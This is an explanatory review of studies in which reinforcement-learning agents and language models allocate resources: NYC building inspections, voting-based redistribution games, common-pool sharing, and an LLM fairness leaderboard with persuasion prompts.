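New York's Department of Buildings receives tens of thousands of complaints a year about boilers, heating, scaffolds and other hazards. It has too few staff to handle them all promptly, so it must choose which to inspect now and which to defer. Aldridge, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling the Queue*, trained agents to make these choices. As with the Indian health calls and the neighbourhood that shares electricity, the agents used real data but made decisions only in a simulation or on past records.

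Unlike JUSTICE, this study rewards equity directly. The reward is a weighted sum of four terms, for speed, cost, equity and keeping homes habitable. The equity term is

−|*n*ₕ/*N*ₕ − *n*ₗ/*N*ₗ|,

where *n* is the number of complaints the agent correctly escalates, *N* is the estimated number of real problems, and the subscripts stand for high-income and low-income neighbourhoods. If the agent correctly escalates 30 out of 100 problems in the first group and 20 out of 100 in the second, the term is −0.1. It rises to 0 if both figures are 30, but also if both are 0. Only the other terms discourage the agent from levelling down.

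Under the department's current rules, the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods get fewer correct escalations per complaint than the richest fifth, even when the complaints are equally severe. An agent trained with the equity term came close to parity between income groups, but handled about 4–7% fewer complaints as a result. An agent trained without it narrowed the gap but did not close it.

It is encouraging that equity requires only a small loss of efficiency, but that calculation depends on knowing where the problems are. Aldridge and colleagues cite earlier research finding that some New York neighbourhoods report the same kind of problem three times faster than others, and that the faster neighbourhoods tend to be richer and whiter. An agent that measures need by counting complaints will therefore underestimate the needs of people who rarely complain.

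The paper proposes a correction based on duplicate complaints, but the printed formula adjusts in the wrong direction. It divides the number of complaints by the share that are not duplicates. Suppose two neighbourhoods have 100 faults each. Residents of the first make 300 complaints, of which 200 are duplicates, and residents of the second make 60, of which 10 are duplicates. The formula estimates 900 faults in the first and 72 in the second, so the second neighbourhood looks even less needy compared with the first than it does in the raw complaints. The paper describes this correction as the most important extension of the work, so it may not have affected the reported results.

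The agents' other results varied by type of complaint. The better of two boiler agents caught 98.7% of the defects in a test set of 167,379 records, but 78% of its escalations were false alarms. The researchers think this is reasonable because they assume missing a defect costs 26 times as much as a false alarm. For lifts, the department's current rule did better than either learning algorithm. The models for housing complaints failed on 2020 records that the researchers had kept out of training.

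An agent trained on past decisions may also keep inspectors away from neighbourhoods the department rarely inspected, because the department's records list few defects there. Aldridge and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of low-priority complaints to break this cycle. They call the agents prototypes and want staff to treat the output as advice.

### A rule trained to win votes

Old records cannot show how people would react to a new way of sharing out resources. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, in which several thousand people played an online investment game for real money.

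Each game has four players. One receives 10 coins a round, and the other three receive an equal amount, which ranges from 2 to 10 coins depending on the group. Everyone decides how much to keep and how much to put into a common fund, which grows by 60%. A rule then divides the fund between the players. The researchers started with three rules that represent familiar political views:

- Strict egalitarian: everyone gets an equal share.
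- Libertarian: everyone gets back their own contribution plus 60%.
- Liberal egalitarian: shares are proportional to the fraction of their coins that players contributed.

Suppose the rich player contributes 5 of 10 coins and the others contribute both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the rules divide it as follows:

| Rule | Rich player | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
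| Strict egalitarian | 4.40 | 4.40 |
| Libertarian | 8.00 | 3.20 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.51 | 5.03 |

The liberal egalitarian rule rewards poorer players for giving all they have, but the rich player ends the round with 7.51 coins, less than the 10 they could have kept. If rich players respond by contributing less, there is less to share.

Koster and colleagues trained an agent to find a rule that would win votes, so the aggregation rule was an election in which each player's vote counted equally. Because training the agent on live games would have taken too long, they first trained neural networks to imitate human players. These virtual players voted mainly based on their payouts relative to their starting coins.

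The agent's rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, except that a player who contributes less than about half of their coins gets almost nothing back. The researchers then had new groups of people play 10 rounds under this rule and 10 under a rival, and asked them which rule they wanted for a final set of paid rounds.

| Rival | Votes for the agent's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
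| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on purely self-interested virtual players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 62.4% |

The human referees had about an hour of training and earned £2 for each vote they won. They gave poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had. However, the agent did not always have an advantage. When the starting coins were most unequal, it won 47.4% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which is not reliably different from an even split.

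Koster and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained to win elections may sacrifice a minority. If our three villages voted, policy A would beat both B and C by two votes to one, and village 3 would be left with 1 unit. The investment game limits this danger because the minority player is rich and can stop contributing. When the rule trained on self-interested virtual players paid mainly the three poorer players, the rich player soon stopped contributing, and the group as a whole ended up with less. Village 3, at the end of the canal, could not put similar pressure on the other villages.

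The players learned the rules only from experience, so their votes do not show whether they would have accepted the agent's rule if somebody had explained it first. The researchers stress that they do not support "AI government" and see the method as a way to develop policies that elected representatives could consider.

### Sharing a pool that people refill

In a second set of experiments, reported in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), the agent maximised the total amount that players kept. The agent shares a pool of 200 units between four people. Each person keeps part of what they receive and returns the rest, which grows by 40% when it goes back into the pool. The pool can never hold more than 200 units, and the game ends if it is empty. To keep the pool full, the players have to return about 71% of what they receive,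 which leaves them 57 units a round between them.

Two simple rules failed for opposite reasons. When everyone received an equal share, people could keep everything without reducing their own future share, and the pool usually collapsed. When shares were proportional to what people had returned in the previous round, anyone who returned nothing in a round received nothing from then on. Of the 40 groups under the proportional rule, 60% still had at least one player after 40 rounds, but none still had all four.

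As before, the researchers trained the agent on virtual players that imitated people, then tested it on real groups. The agent produced a total about 150% higher than the proportional rule did, with a Gini index of just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4 for the rule. It kept 65% of games going to the end, and more than half of those games still had all four players.

When the pool was full, the agent divided it almost equally. When the pool ran low, the agent favoured people who returned more and cut off those who did not, but usually for only one to five rounds. It then made them a generous offer to bring them back.

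The agent shared the resource more equally than the proportional rule did, even though it was not rewarded for equality. In the village example, a higher total meant a less equal division. In this game, however, people who receive nothing cannot put anything back, so permanently excluding them eventually shrinks the total. Maximising the total may therefore protect the worst off when recipients help to replenish the resource, but an agent has no such reason to look after people who can never put anything back.

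#### A simpler rule that people preferred

The trained network was hard to explain, so Koster and colleagues wrote a simple formula that imitates it. The rule gives out a fraction *w* of the pool in equal shares and the rest in proportion to what people last returned, where

*w* = (*R*/200)²²

and *R* is the current size of the pool. With 200 units in the pool, everyone gets the same. At 190 units, only about 32% of the pool goes out in equal shares, and at 180 only about 10%.

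In the next experiment, the formula's and the agent's totals did not differ reliably, and the formula's outcomes were more equal. The researchers then used all their data to train a better agent, which achieved a higher total than the formula, but again with more inequality.

Players clearly preferred the formula to the agent. They found it fairer and easier to understand, and they were more willing to play under it again. But the instructions explained how the formula would respond to a full or nearly empty pool, and described the agent only as aiming to help everyone make as much money as possible. Players may therefore have preferred the formula partly because they knew how it worked, which is still a good reason for a public body to choose a rule it can explain.

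The effect does not seem to depend on inexperience. When groups played three games in a row in a final experiment, their totals rose from the first game to the third under the new agent and fell under the proportional rule. All the participants came from the UK and the US, though, and played for small sums. People who lose access to a necessity such as water for five rounds may not be willing to wait for a generous offer.

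### Many overlapping pools

Real commons usually have more than one pool or more than four users. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) simulates 50 individuals in a network. Each individual has a pool that it shares with its neighbours, and it also belongs to each neighbour's pool. Contributions to a pool grow by up to 50%, and a learned allocator divides the result among the members. Individuals tend to copy neighbours who are doing better, and those with too few resources cannot contribute.

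The simple rules failed much as they had with people. Under equal sharing, almost everyone stopped contributing and resources fell to nearly zero. Under proportional sharing, about half kept contributing and the Gini index reached about 0.65. The researchers rewarded their allocator for raising average resources. With this allocator, on networks with a few highly connected members, almost everyone was contributing after 200 steps and the Gini index was about 0.3.

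This result is less independent support for Koster and colleagues' results than it appears. All eight attempts to train the allocator without guidance failed. Seven of eight succeeded when the allocator could imitate three hand-written rules early in training, including an adapted version of the formula from the human experiments. All eight failed again when the researchers left that rule out.

Here too, the researchers replaced the network with a simpler rule, which depends on the resources in each pool and how many connections the pool's central member has. When that member is poorly connected, the rule sometimes lets them keep more of their own resources. It mostly rewards contributions in pools around moderately connected members, and divides resources more equally in pools around the best-connected members when resources are plentiful.

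The simple rule was also more reliable. In runs of 20,000 steps on new networks, the original allocator began well but deteriorated on two of the four network types, where inequality rose sharply. The simple rule kept cooperation high on all four. These runs involved no people, and simulated individuals who copy their neighbours according to a formula may behave quite differently from farmers or fishers. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) points out that the results of such simulations are only as valid as the model behind them.

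### Language models as allocators

In all the studies so far, someone chose what the allocator should maximise, or at least which objectives it should balance. A general-purpose language model can also share out resources, but nobody has given it a rule for doing so, so researchers have to infer its priorities from how it allocates.

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma et al., 2025) tested 20 models as sole allocators. Each distributed a series of 50 questions among 12 recipients, which were smaller language models of varying ability. The questions stood for job opportunities, so a recipient that got more counted as better off. If a recipient answered wrongly, the allocator could reassign the question. After each round, the allocator received feedback on how efficient and equal its choices had been so far.

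Efficiency here means correct answers divided by their cost, which depends on their length. Equality is one minus the Gini index of the number of questions each recipient has received. The researchers multiply the two to get a combined score, but this is their yardstick and not necessarily what a model was trying to achieve. The table compares four of the models with three simple strategies:

| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency | Combined score |
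|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (highest-scoring model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Kimi-K2 (most equal model) | 0.637 | 47.61 | 28.48 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (most efficient model) | 0.446 | 69.46 | 28.06 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Choose at random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Choose whoever has had the fewest questions | **0.959** | 38.90 | **36.46** |
| Choose from the most efficient so far | 0.250 | **122.19** | 31.24 |

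Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian lean, because they accept severe inequality for the sake of efficiency. All 20 models did produce less equal allocations than random choice. But a competent utilitarian should also be efficient, and no model came close to the efficiency of a simple strategy that favours the most efficient recipients. Much of the inequality therefore added very little efficiency. GPT-5-High, for example, was both less equal and less efficient than DeepSeek-V3.

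The researchers' analysis suggests another explanation, which is that some of the lowest-scoring models kept relying on the ratings of each recipient's general ability that they saw at the start, even when actual results pointed elsewhere. The set-up may have encouraged this, since the allocator's input included only the three most recent turns. An agent that gives village 1 most of the water might care only about the total, or it might be wrong about which village makes the best use of it, and its choices alone may not reveal which explanation is right.

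#### Prompts and pressure

The models' priorities also shifted easily. When Shi and colleagues limited the allocator's explanation to one sentence, DeepSeek-V3's equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose. Other models changed in the same direction.

They then tried four kinds of persuasion on ten of the models. Offering rewards for equal distributions and threatening penalties for unequal ones each raised equality by 0.08 on average. Appeals to social norms raised it by 0.03, and appeals to fairness as a value in itself by 0.02. The effects varied widely between models. When threatened with penalties, Claude Sonnet 4 raised its equality score from 0.49 to about 0.72 and lost about a quarter of its efficiency, while DeepSeek-V3.1's allocations became slightly less equal.

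All four prompts contained arguments for equality, so the results partly show that models follow their instructions. This is useful to an authority that knows what it wants, but it also creates a risk that whoever writes the prompt can change who gets what without announcing a new policy. A published formula like the one for the common pool would at least make such a change visible.

These models date from 2025, and their scores are weak evidence of how newer ones would behave. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) covers a more recent model but addresses a different question. The study gave models a share of some goods, asked whether they found it acceptable, and compared their answers with those of 150 people in the same situations. In one example, four pirates divide a treasure that the model values at $236, and the model receives items worth $73, which is more than a quarter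 of the total.

The models' answers matched the corresponding human answers between 55% and 67% of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model, matched 61% of the time, less often than a much smaller model. The models applied stricter standards than people did, and were especially likely to accept a division in which they would not prefer anyone else's share.

The wording of the question mattered here too. Models whose reasoning the researchers examined tended to check whether their share was large enough when asked if it was acceptable, and to look for the best deal for themselves when they could swap shares with another pirate. People sometimes accepted a swap that helped somebody else at their own expense, but the models almost never did. This does not show that the models would be ungenerous when dividing goods among others, where they have nothing to lose.
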